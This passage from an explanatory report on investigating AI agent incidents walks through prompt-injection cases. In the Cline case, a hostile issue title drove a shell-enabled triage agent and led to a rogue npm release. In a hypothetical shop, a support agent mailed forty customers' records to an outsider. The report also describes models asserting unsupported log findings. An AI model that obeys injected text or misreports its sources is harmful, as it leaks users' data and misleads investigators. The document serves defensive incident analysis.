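The loss of usefulness may shrink as models improve. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o, because o1 was better at working with hidden data. The loss also depends on the agent's job. The furniture shop would lose little, since no legitimate ticket requires forty other customers' records or a reply to an unknown address. Copilot's users would lose answers they ask for every day, so the case for calling the design the root cause is stronger for the shop than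 for EchoLeak.

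## The view that ordinary security failures are the root cause

Some security companies argue that ordinary security faults around an agent determine how much damage an injection does. They compare an injection to a stolen password, which only lets the attacker in. How far the attacker gets depends on familiar failings, such as broad permissions, shared credentials, incomplete revocation and unanswered vulnerability reports. A company can repair these faults even if it is unwilling to give up any of the agent's abilities.

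The security company Snyk, in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), took this view of an attack on the coding tool Cline. Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, wrote that the attack stood out for combining familiar weaknesses, "not for any single novel technique". It described Cline's agent under the heading "An AI agent with too many permissions".

McKerchar (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos. The post discusses tests in which Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems, partly through weak passwords and reused credentials. McKerchar wrote of AI and human attackers, "The controls that stop one stop the other." No outsider had planted instructions in those tests, so they support only part of the view, namely that ordinary controls can hold back a misbehaving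 agent.

Government agencies from five countries took a milder position in May 2026. Their joint guidance strongly recommends fitting the risks of agents into an organisation's existing security model, according to GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*. But CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed "emergent behaviors" among the new risks when it announced the guidance, and an ordinary security checklist is unlikely to cover those.

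### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with more than five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its developers set up an agent to sort new issues, the problem reports that users file in its GitHub repository. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands, which can do almost anything on the machine that runs them.

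The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the scaffolding copied each issue's title straight into the model's context. When Khan tried an injection on a copy of the repository, the model, Claude Opus 4.5, followed it in every attempt and installed a package containing his code. In Gray Swan's test, just 4.7% of single attempts against this model had succeeded. Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made, but the published average would have been a poor guide to this agent.

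The agent had no access to the credentials for publishing Cline's releases, but its job on GitHub shared a cache (files stored to speed up later jobs) with the job that built Cline's nightly test releases. An attacker who controlled the agent's job could replace files in the cache. The nightly job, which had publishing credentials, would then load and run those files.

Those credentials also worked for regular releases. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension issue credentials per publisher rather than per extension. Cline also published test and regular versions of its command-line tool under the same package name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

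Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He followed up on January 8, January 18 and February 7, once by messaging the chief executive, but got no substantive reply. On February 9 he published his findings. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the agent and begun replacing its credentials. But its staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page, but it showed no active tokens.

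The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied on February 11 that all earlier tokens "are revoked and no longer valid".

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that an outside monitoring service flagged the release 14 minutes later because it had not come from Cline's usual automated build. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after its release.

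Likhith puts the number of downloads at roughly 4,000. Some were probably automated builds, so fewer people may have been affected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline found no unauthorised release of its editor extensions and says nobody accessed user data.

Cline has since made several changes:

- It removed the triage agent, and any future automation of this kind will have read-only tools and no shell.
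- Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache.
- npm releases now rely only on short-lived credentials tied to a specific build.
- Staff who replace a credential must check the credential itself, not just a dashboard.

The company is also setting deadlines for handling vulnerability reports and working with outside firms to audit its build systems.

### Causes the postmortem names and omits

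Cline's postmortem is unusually frank about the company's mistakes, but outsiders have added several facts that change the lessons of the incident. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, examined the package's metadata. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), by security researcher Michael Bargury, reconstructed the attack from public traces.

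| Condition | Does Cline name it as a cause? | What outsiders add |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could direct an agent that had a shell | Yes | Khan's injection worked in every attempt |
| The agent's job and the release job shared a cache | Yes | Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly builds from January 31 to February 3 |
| Test-release credentials could publish regular releases | No | Khan and Snyk both identify this |
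| Nobody acted on the report of January 1 | Yes, but without explaining why | Khan lists his further attempts to make contact |
| Staff deleted the wrong npm token | Yes | Khan passed on a warning a week before the release |
| npm still accepted long-lived tokens for the package | No, although Cline has fixed it | Plate infers that Cline had set up the safer method without disabling the old one |
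| An attacker targeted the agent before the public disclosure | No, and Cline gives no date for the theft | Bargury dates the hostile issue to January 28 |

The postmortem's most important omission is the warning that gave Cline a specific reason to test the token on February 10. Leaving it out makes the mistake look like a slip that a misleading dashboard concealed. A blameless review would examine why staff trusted the dashboard over the warning. Cline did admit to Khan after the release, "You were right".

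Plate's finding suggests a different fix. npm strongly recommends that developers who adopt short-lived credentials also restrict publishing with older tokens. If Cline had restricted its older tokens, the stolen one could not have published version 2.3.0, whichever token the staff deleted.

Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity with Raptor, an AI forensic tool. In a first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, he says the tool found a deleted malicious issue within five minutes. An unknown account had opened the issue on January 28, then closed and renamed it about five minutes later. This was 12 days before Khan's disclosure, so the attacker cannot have got the idea from it. Bargury thinks the attacker found Khan's test repository, which was public at the time. If so, Cline had almost four weeks after Khan's first report to fix the vulnerability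 before anyone exploited it.

The identity of the publisher is less certain. In his published report, Bargury expresses high confidence that the person behind the issue also published the rogue release. But in his working notes, the *Claude Code transcript* (2026), Claude Code had rated that claim "LOW" because it found no direct evidence. An earlier draft gave medium confidence that Khan ran the attacking account, until Khan denied it.

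The link between the issue and the stolen token is also an inference. The public archive has no record of what the agent did after reading the issue's title, and Cline's postmortem includes no log of the run. Khan calls the agent "the most obvious path", and the failed nightly builds fit that explanation. *Incident 1680* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, rightly says that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the agent.

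Bargury also disputes Cline's official advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces. The advisory rates the severity as low and doesn't mention prompt injection. Plate agrees that the impact was low and compares the attack to a prank, while Bargury calls the severity "as high as it gets". Plate is judging the actual harm and Bargury the potential harm. OpenClaw did little harm, but whoever held the token could have published almost anything to Cline's command-line users. Bargury thinks the attacker was more likely demonstrating a flaw than running a malicious campaign.

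### Revoking stolen credentials

Companies usually respond to a leaked credential by rotating it, which means issuing a new one and disabling the old one. The attacker can keep using the old credential until it is disabled. Cline now requires staff to confirm that it has been disabled, either by testing the revocation or by matching the credential's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it. For either check, investigators need to know which credentials the attacker could have reached, so they should record that before anyone deletes tokens.

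Aqua Security made a similar mistake with Trivy, its open-source security scanner. According to the company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub job in late February 2026 and took a privileged token. Aqua rotated its credentials on March 1, but the rotation was "not fully comprehensive". On March 19 the attackers used a credential that was still valid to publish malicious releases, and they returned three days later. Aqua does not mention prompt injection in its account. Attackers can evidently return after an incomplete revocation however they first got in, which supports the claim that this part of the Cline incident was an ordinary security failure.

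Revoking a stolen credential can prevent harm only if some time passes between its theft and its use. If the attacker stole Cline's token soon after January 28, the company had nearly three weeks to disable it. The furniture shop had no such interval, because its customers' data had leaked once the mail server accepted the email, and nobody can revoke a home address or an order history. The shop's corrections therefore have to work before or during the leak.

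### The postmortem an ordinary security team would write

An investigator at the furniture shop who held this view might write:

> The root cause is that we gave the support agent's account more access than its job required and did not monitor how the agent used it. The account could read every customer's record, and nobody received an alert when the agent read forty records for one ticket and emailed them to an outside address. We will limit the account to one customer per ticket, block bulk emails of customer data, and alert staff to unusual lookups.

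The entry overlaps with the one that attributes the leak to the system's design, since both would restrict lookups. But it adds monitoring, which might have alerted the shop to the leak the same morning instead of eleven days later. Because the entry doesn't mention AI, it could also describe a leak caused by a careless employee or a faulty script, and a security team could act on it without knowing anything about language models.

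That is a practical advantage, but an investigator who writes that an agent had "more access than its job required" is already assuming that the model can mistake a complaint for an instruction. Few managers would have called the same access excessive for a human clerk, who can tell the two apart.

### Whether injection is just another way in

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Clinejection*, includes all the ordinary failures in his account of the attack on Cline, but describes the attack as a chain that "started with a prompt injection attack" in the title of an issue written by a stranger. He notes that the triage agent lacked the important secrets, which should have limited the damage, but that the shared cache undid this protection. He also faults Cline for not handling Khan's report promptly.

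Khan likewise says the individual techniques were not new, but he thinks agents with broad tool access make them easier to use. Before, an attacker trying to reach a project's build system generally had to contribute code, take over a developer's account or find a build job that ran outsiders' code. With Cline's agent, opening an issue was enough. Calling the failure "ordinary" understates this difference if the word means that nothing important had changed.

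Defenders of the view can reply that every later step had a known remedy. Khan and Snyk both recommend building releases without the shared cache, which would have kept the attacker away from the publishing credentials by this route. They also recommend giving test releases separate credentials, so that a stolen test credential would have been useless for a regular release. Even after the theft, Cline could have stopped the release by restricting npm to short-lived credentials or testing the old token.

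Proponents of this view can also argue that the first step was an ordinary mistake. Cline writes that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", and no competent team would do that on purpose. But the equivalence holds only because models follow instructions in the text they read. Someone who didn't know this would have seen only a tool for sorting bug reports. Snyk concedes that a guide to securing build systems won't cover attacks written in ordinary language, just as a scanner for injections won't catch a poisoned cache.

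Broader evidence is mixed. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) sorted GitHub's security advisories for LLM-related software by type of flaw and concluded that "No distinct LLM-specific implementation weakness emerges". Most of the flaws were familiar, such as command injection and unsafe handling of untrusted data. But advisories can omit how an attack began. Cline's advisory, for example, has no flaw category, so a count by flaw type would not record the prompt injection.

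*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) separated 41 flaws that attackers trigger through a model's action from 75 other flaws in LLM software, and tested how well 20 combinations of AI agent and model could repair them. The flaws that involved a model's action were consistently harder and more expensive to repair. This suggests that the two kinds of flaw really do differ, although a repair that is hard for an AI agent may be easy for a company that can remove a permission.

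Cline could remove its triage agent's shell access, because sorting bug reports doesn't require it. Removing permissions would help less with Cline's main product, as with Copilot, because a coding agent has to run commands.

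## The view that there is no single root cause

The rogue Cline release depended on many conditions, including an agent with shell access and a stolen token that stayed active, and removing any one of them would probably have prevented it. People who blame the model, the system's design or ordinary security failures each pick a root cause from among such conditions. Some safety researchers in medicine and aviation argue that picking a single root cause is a mistake.

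### Several conditions, each of them necessary

Cook, a physician, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that hospitals, power stations and transport systems have so many layers of defence that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. Accidents happen when several small faults combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cook therefore considers it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, and thinks people do so because they need something specific to blame.

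EchoLeak fits this description, since any one of three fixes would have stopped it. But Cook's argument shows only that no condition was sufficient by itself. A company can still reasonably choose one condition to fix first.

Cook also explains why people leave such faults in place. Complex systems always contain flaws, and the people running them treat each flaw as minor because it can't cause an accident on its own. The furniture shop's email tool could send to any address, which was convenient and did no harm until someone submitted a hostile ticket.

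Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an investigation method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) that doesn't look for a root cause. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call the search for one "root cause seduction". The search gives investigators an illusion of control, and they usually settle on an operator's error or a technical fault. They then fix the symptom but not the process behind it, and the same accident happens again.

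CAST treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators identify the people, organisations and equipment that were meant to keep the system safe, and ask why their controls were inadequate. If somebody made a bad decision, investigators ask why it seemed sensible at the time. At the furniture shop, they would ask why anyone thought a list of known attack phrases was enough protection for a public form, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the agent's permissions.

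### Four levels of failure in aviation

Investigators in aviation often sort contributing factors with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, describe how they developed it from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. Human error plays some part in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents, but they compare blaming the crew alone to telling patients that they are "sick" without looking for the disease. HFACS has four levels:

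- Unsafe acts are the crew's own errors, such as misjudging altitude, and their deliberate violations of rules.
- Preconditions include fatigue, illness and poor communication in the cockpit.
- Unsafe supervision includes poor guidance, badly matched crews and known problems that a supervisor leaves uncorrected.
- Organisational influences include budgets, culture and procedures.

In 1982 an airliner crashed into the Potomac River near Washington after the captain repeatedly dismissed the first officer's concerns about the engine instruments. The captain's decision to continue was an unsafe act, but Shappell and Wiegmann suggest that the choice of crew may have contributed equally to the crash, because junior co-pilots often struggle to challenge a domineering captain.

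The same levels fit some software incidents. If anyone in charge at Cline had read Khan's report, Cline's failure to act on it would count as unsafe supervision.

### Adapting the approach to agents

Ezell and colleagues drew on HFACS and similar methods to design a scheme for agents. It has three groups of factors.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, so they can cause whole classes of incidents. They include the data and feedback used in training, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding. These factors can combine in ways that surprise even the developer. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users too much. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, had caused the problem together.

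Contextual factors are specific to a deployment or task. The task may be vague or conflict with the agent's other instructions. Tools may be faulty, insecure or more powerful than the task requires. Information may be missing, false or malicious, and injected instructions are an example of malicious information.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carries out the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four functions that an agent performs in order, and give the example of a coding assistant adding payments to a website:

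1. Observation: the agent overlooks an existing part of the code and plans to build a duplicate.
2. Understanding: it doesn't recognise that a subscription requires repeated billing.
3. Decision-making: it designs its own form for card details when the payment company offers a safer one.
4. Action execution: it writes the code but leaves out the error handling.

In this scheme, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come immediately before the harm. An investigator who finds a cognitive error still has to ask what produced it. The categories only suggest hypotheses, and investigators need detailed records to test them.

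### The furniture shop, factor by factor

Applied to the furniture shop, the scheme gives the following results.

| Factor | What happened at the shop | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Training and learning methods | The model had not learned to ignore strangers' instructions reliably | Use a more resistant model |
| System prompt | The developer told the agent to look up whatever it needed and didn't forbid sending records to other people | State whose records it may send, and to whom |
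| Scaffolding | The filter recognised only known phrases, and no code checked whether a ticket justified forty lookups | Limit lookups in code |
| Task | The agent had to answer every ticket and had instructions to refer only refunds to staff | Let it refer suspicious tickets too |
| Tools | The agent could look up any customer and email any address | Send replies only to the address on the order |
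| Information | Text from a public form entered the same context as private records | Have a separate model extract the order number |
| Observation | No clear error, since the agent acted on the hostile paragraph | None |
| Understanding | The agent may have treated the paragraph as a legitimate instruction | Label ticket text as untrusted |
| Decision-making | The agent may have identified the request as improper and complied anyway | Train and test the model to refuse |
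| Action execution | No error, since the lookups and the email worked | None |

Each of the three earlier views appears in this table. The first row is the model developer's problem, the tools and information rows describe the dangerous combination of abilities, and an ordinary security team would start with the tools and scaffolding. People who hold these views could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about which row to correct. They also control different rows. The shop, for example, can restrict its email tool right away but can't retrain the model.

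The understanding and decision-making rows are alternative explanations. The agent would have sent the same email whether it mistook the paragraph for a legitimate instruction or suspected an attack but complied anyway. Better labels might help only in the first case.

No row covers the manager who approved the agent or the decision to let it work without supervision. Ezell and colleagues mention organisational practices when describing the methods they drew on, but none of their categories specifically covers those practices. The two upper levels of HFACS are therefore largely missing, and an investigator should add them.

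### Growing used to the risk

One organisational cause is "normalisation of deviance", in which an organisation relaxes its standards without suffering for it and comes to treat the lower standard as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her work on the Space Shuttle Challenger disaster of 1986. NASA had found damage to the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until a seal failed and seven people died.

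In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI. He argued that because nothing has yet gone badly wrong, companies are growing used to trusting the output of language models, even though it is unreliable and attackers can influence it. Willison (2025) shares the concern in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post named after Rehberger's essay. He asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

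Suppose the furniture shop's staff read every draft for the first month, found nothing wrong and stopped. The drafts were replies to ordinary customers, so they gave almost no evidence about how the agent would treat a hostile ticket, though the staff's confidence would be understandable. HFACS has a similar category, routine violations, for habitual rule-breaking that supervisors tolerate. When investigators find a routine violation, they have to look further up the chain of command for the people who didn't enforce the rule.

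Normalisation of deviance is a plausible explanation for many agent incidents, but it's hard to prove. Cline's long silence after Khan's report might mean that its staff had grown comfortable with the risk, or just that nobody was checking the inbox. Cook warns that people who know how an incident ended find the early signs more obvious than they were. So investigators should look for evidence from before the incident, such as a message where someone proposes to stop reading the drafts and says why.

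### Deciding what to correct first

The scheme doesn't rank contributing factors, even though a company that finds ten may have time to correct only two. A long list could also let a company avoid admitting that one of its decisions mattered much more than the others.

Hospitals provide some evidence that investigators struggle to turn contributing factors into good corrections. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 Australian investigations of serious incidents. Nearly a quarter identified no contributing factors. Of the factors identified, 47% concerned the people involved, such as staff communication or the patient's condition. Bowditch and colleagues rated 43% of the recommendations as weak, 51% as medium and about 6% as strong, based on how likely each was to work and last.

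Their grading of recommendations would also help the furniture shop. Weak recommendations, such as more training, rely on people to behave differently. Strong ones, such as changing an electronic form so that only senior doctors can authorise certain changes, rely less on behaviour. Adding "be careful with customer data" to the shop's system prompt resembles a weak recommendation because it relies on the model to behave differently, while adding code that rejects any address not on the order resembles a strong one.

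The study doesn't show that a broader method would have produced better recommendations. Root cause analysis was the most common method, at 39%, and only four investigations used AcciMap, which maps causes across a whole system. Bowditch and colleagues also note little evidence that investigations of any kind have reduced harm to patients.

Aviation has a more detailed way to set priorities. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* describes the Human Factors Intervention Matrix, which pairs each HFACS category with five types of correction. Investigators then assess each proposal for cost, acceptability, feasibility, effectiveness and sustainability. A company could do the same with the factors in an agent incident.

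Part of Cook's advice on corrections doesn't apply to attacks. He thinks that blocking the last step before an accident achieves little and makes the system more complicated, because the underlying faults keep changing and the identical accident is already very unlikely to recur. But an attacker can resubmit a ticket that worked, and Trivy's attackers returned when they still had a working credential. The shop should close the route that the attacker used, even if it then works on deeper problems.

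A postmortem in this tradition would leave out the line for the root cause:

> Several factors contributed to the incident: the model followed an instruction in a public ticket, the agent could look up any customer and email any address, the filter checked only for known phrases, and nobody reviewed the agent's replies. We will first restrict replies to the address on the order, because this is quick and works whether or not we recognise an attack. We will then limit lookups to one customer per ticket and have staff check a sample of replies every week.

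### Overlapping categories and the word "understanding"

Ezell and colleagues concede that their categories overlap. For example, an agent's reward function, which scores its behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of the task. They argue that the categories exist to help people find corrective actions, so investigators should put a factor in whichever category best serves that purpose, or in two if necessary. This is a good answer for a single postmortem, since the furniture shop will make the same change to its email tool whether it files the problem under tools or scaffolding.

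This answer is weaker for anyone who wants to compare hundreds of incidents, because the totals mean little if investigators classify the same problem differently. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, wrote that five of the six studies that specifically tested the consistency of HFACS had found it unreliable. In three of them, overall agreement looked acceptable mainly because investigators agreed on which categories clearly did not apply. The Air Force had already stopped using its version of HFACS for less serious ground accidents.

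In a response published with the letter, Shappell blamed poor training and the nearly 150 subcategories that the military had added. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) supports him. In that study, 125 safety professionals who had just taken a two-day course classified 95 factors from real accidents, and the results were consistent. But Shappell and Wiegmann were among the researchers, and the participants did not have to extract the factors from the accidents themselves, which is much of an investigator's work. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports that both controllers and human factors specialists had low agreement on military air traffic control incidents, even on the main categories. Ezell and colleagues report no such test of their own scheme.

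The cognitive categories raise another problem, because "understanding" and "decision-making" suggest a mind like a person's. Ezell and colleagues reply that a cognitive error is an observable flaw in an agent's output or behaviour, and that the term doesn't imply a human-like mental state. For example, some models refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when the same request arrives in base64, a standard way of encoding text. Calling this a failure of understanding groups it with similar failures, such as being able to do a task in English but not in another language, and suggests what else to test.

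That reply works well for patterns across many runs, where investigators can vary the input and see how the behaviour changes. It works less well for the furniture shop's single run, because the email doesn't show whether the agent failed in understanding or in decision-making. Ezell and colleagues accept that the science of how agents process information is not yet advanced enough to support more precise categories. For now, the shop's investigator could write that the agent followed an instruction in a public ticket, and leave both possibilities open.

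## What has to be recorded for the cause to be found

Even the cautious finding that the agent followed an instruction in a public ticket depends on records the furniture shop may not have kept. The mail server's log shows that an email went out, and the ticket is still in the database, but neither shows that the hostile paragraph was in the model's context when the agent looked up the forty customers.

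Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three kinds of record. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffolding. System documentation covers how the developer built and changed the agent, and investigators may also need access to the system itself. Tool information covers what each tool could do and what it did during the run.

| Record | Question it answers | At the furniture shop |
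|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outside text | What did the model read before it acted? | Whether the hostile paragraph was in the context |
| Logs of scaffolding components | Did a filter fail, or never run? | Whether the phrase filter checked the whole ticket |
| Model's reasoning, responses and tool calls | What did the agent do, and what reasons did it write down? | The lookup, the email and any remark about the paragraph |
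| Timestamps and identifiers | Which events belong to the same run? | Which ticket the agent was handling at the time |
| System documentation and change logs | Had the model or scaffolding recently changed? | Whether an update had weakened the filter |
| Model version and settings | Can anyone run the same system again? | Whether the shop can still test that model |
| Tool permissions, documentation and state | What could the agent reach at the time? | Whether the email tool accepted any address that day |

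Tool settings are easy to lose because people change them after an incident. If an engineer restricted the email tool as soon as they heard about the leak, an investigator arriving the next day would find a tool that looked safe. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. The model's version and settings matter mainly for rerunning the incident, and an exact replay may need more, such as the state of the random number generator.

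For EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues had only public information, so they couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed in understanding or in decision-making. To narrow it down, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and reasoning, and the change log for Microsoft's patch.

### The conversation and the context

A saved conversation can differ from what the model read. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the scaffolding may drop the oldest messages, shorten a long tool result, or replace earlier steps with a summary.

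The saved ticket may differ from what the model read. If the shop's scaffolding passed on only the first 2,000 characters of each ticket, and the hostile paragraph came after that, the model would never have read the paragraph and the shop would be blaming the wrong text. If the scaffolding had instead replaced the ticket with a summary that repeated the attacker's request, the model would have acted on the summary, which might be labelled as the agent's own notes. An investigator who searched that context for the ticket's wording would find nothing.

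Investigators need the exact input to every model call, as well as the original documents. Separate logs for each scaffolding component would show where the text changed. If the application doesn't log its internal function calls, investigators may be unable to tell which call first let the hostile text in.

Minor tool output, such as error messages, belongs in the log too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, included a file path containing the word "benchmark". This revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers noticed only later.

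### What logging software records by default

Developers often use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces as it runs. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can export records through it. In a typical trace, one entry covers the agent's whole run, with an entry beneath it for each model call and tool call.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* groups the information these entries can contain by how strongly the project recommends including it.

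| Level | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, model provider |
| Required if available or applicable | Model requested, conversation identifier, type of error, random seed |
| Recommended | Model that answered, temperature, token counts, tool name |
| Opt-in | System instructions, messages to and from the model, tool definitions, tool arguments and results, search queries and retrieved documents |

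The last row contains nearly everything an investigator would want to read. With default settings, the furniture shop would have a record that the agent read a ticket, looked something up, sent two emails and finished. The token count would jump after the lookup, and two emails for one ticket might look odd. But the trace would not contain the ticket's text, the customers' names or the address that received them. The shop could recover some of this from its ticket database and mail server. A company hit by an attack like EchoLeak would have more trouble, because even the list of documents the assistant retrieved is not recorded by default.

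The project has sensible reasons for this. Prompts and responses are large and often private, storing them costs money, and the engineers who watch for slow responses may have no right to read customers' letters. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* confirms that the records include only metadata by default, such as model names, token counts and durations. Apache Airflow's *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)* describes the same default in Airflow, a widely used tool for scheduling data jobs. The default suits a team investigating a slow agent, but a team that needs to explain a leak will discover it too late, because nobody can turn on content logging for a run that has already happened.

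Even when content logging is switched on, the software may shorten messages before saving them, so the log can contain less than the model read. The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development, and had made no official release there by August 21.

### Files missing from Copilot's audit log

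A company's audit records can be incomplete even when all its logging is switched on. When an employee uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft automatically records who asked, when, and which files Copilot opened to answer. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman reports finding in July 2025 that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the file appearing in that record. He discovered the problem by accident while testing his own product, then found that a user could cause it deliberately.

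Korman reported the gap to Microsoft, which finished fixing it in mid-August. Microsoft rated it "important" but issued no CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, and told Korman it did not plan to notify customers. Microsoft first said it issued none because customers did not need to act, although EchoLeak had received a CVE and required no action either. It then said that only vulnerabilities rated "critical" qualified. Korman accepts that this matches Microsoft's policy but thinks the policy is wrong, since companies legally required to track file access could not know that their logs were incomplete.

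The gap had been public for about a year. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, who later investigated the Cline attack, demonstrated it at a security conference in August 2024. The gap therefore existed throughout the months when EchoLeak worked, and a customer who searched the audit records for signs of that attack could not have concluded from a file's absence that Copilot had not accessed it.

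*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test after the fix in which the files appeared in the audit records again. The full response was stored separately, in a compliance record in the user's mailbox. Microsoft's incident playbook, quoted in TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, warns that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text", so an investigator has to match the two sets of records. Microsoft says the audit record also has a field for whether its software detected an injection in a file that Copilot opened. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier, so a similar attack might well leave that field negative.

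*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports a similar problem in Microsoft's tool for building agents. According to the paper, the tool failed to log four kinds of change to an agent's settings, and logging for two of them was still unreliable months after an initial fix. In both cases, outsiders found the gap by doing something and checking whether it appeared in the log. The furniture shop could run the same check on its own agent in an afternoon.

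### A correct guess and a supported finding

A log can contain all the relevant text and still lack the links between its parts. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, Sungkyunkwan University, 2026) tested what happens when a model reads such a log and reports on what an agent did.

Yun and colleagues used saved runs of AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks, with agents built on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before each tool call, the agent had to explain the action and list the inputs behind it, using short identifiers such as "in-3". A separate table linked each identifier to a record in the log. The researchers applied a fixed rule to each of 96 runs to pick one action and one value in it, such as the account number in a transfer. The rule didn't fit 32 runs, which left 64 cases. The selection did not depend on whether an attack had succeeded.

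Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read each log and answered three questions:

1. Does the value appear in the user's genuine request?
2. Which earlier outside records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

Let H be the set of earlier outside records that contain the value, B the set of identifiers that the agent cited, and m the table that maps each identifier to a record. The third answer is J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}, the records in H that the agent cited. Without m, nobody can work out J unless H or B is empty.

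In one case involving a bill, the agent opened a file, and the log saved its contents as act-01.result, including the account number of the company to be paid. In its next action, act-02, the agent sent money to that account and cited in-3.

The first question can't be answered because Yun and colleagues withheld the user's request. The answer to the second is act-01.result. The bank's confirmation of the transfer also contains the account number, but it came too late to be the source. The answer to the third depends on what in-3 refers to. The bill is an obvious candidate because the agent had just read it, but only the table in the log establishes the link, in the row in-3 → act-01.result.

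Sonnet guessed the correct answer, "act-01.result", without the table. It gave the same answer with the table, and anyone could then check that answer against the table.

Of the 64 cases, 28 needed the table in this way. In the other 36, either the agent had left out its list of citations or the answer was an empty set regardless of what the identifiers meant. The results for the 28 were as follows.

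| Reader | Table supplied | Rightly declined to answer | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that matched the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Sonnet found text reliably, answering the second question correctly in all 64 cases without the table. Its error was asserting links that the records it was given didn't show. Grading against the full record would have marked 22 of its 26 unsupported answers correct. Asking a second model wouldn't have exposed the problem in 11 cases, because both models gave the same unsupported answer and it matched the full record.

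Even the right answers in these banking tasks are open to objection, because the obvious source was usually the true one, and an attacker has every reason to make an innocent record look like the source. Yun and colleagues had planned an attack of that kind in the earlier experiment that produced the runs, but none of its 214 completed runs delivered the hostile text, so nobody knows how often the guesses would have been right against an attacker trying to mislead the reader.

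The researchers also replaced the identifiers with random labels, which might have discouraged guessing. Luna's unsupported answers fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet still gave 26. Adding the agent's explanations to a bare tool log didn't help the readers find where a value came from. Luna's score on the second question fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63. A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers gave the justified answer to the third question in every case, because it declined to answer whenever the link was missing. Even with the table, each model gave 15 answers out of 64 that the evidence did not justify.

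The study covers 13 tasks at one simulated bank and involved no human investigators. Yun and colleagues removed the identifier table themselves, so their results don't show how often real logs lack one. Still, their advice is easy to follow. They advise developers to save the table along with the tool calls and results in order, the user's genuine request, and the agent's own account, clearly labeled as model-written. If the shop's agent had noted that it was acting on "item 4", the shop would need to know which ticket was item 4 in that run. Even then, the citation would only show what the agent said it relied on.

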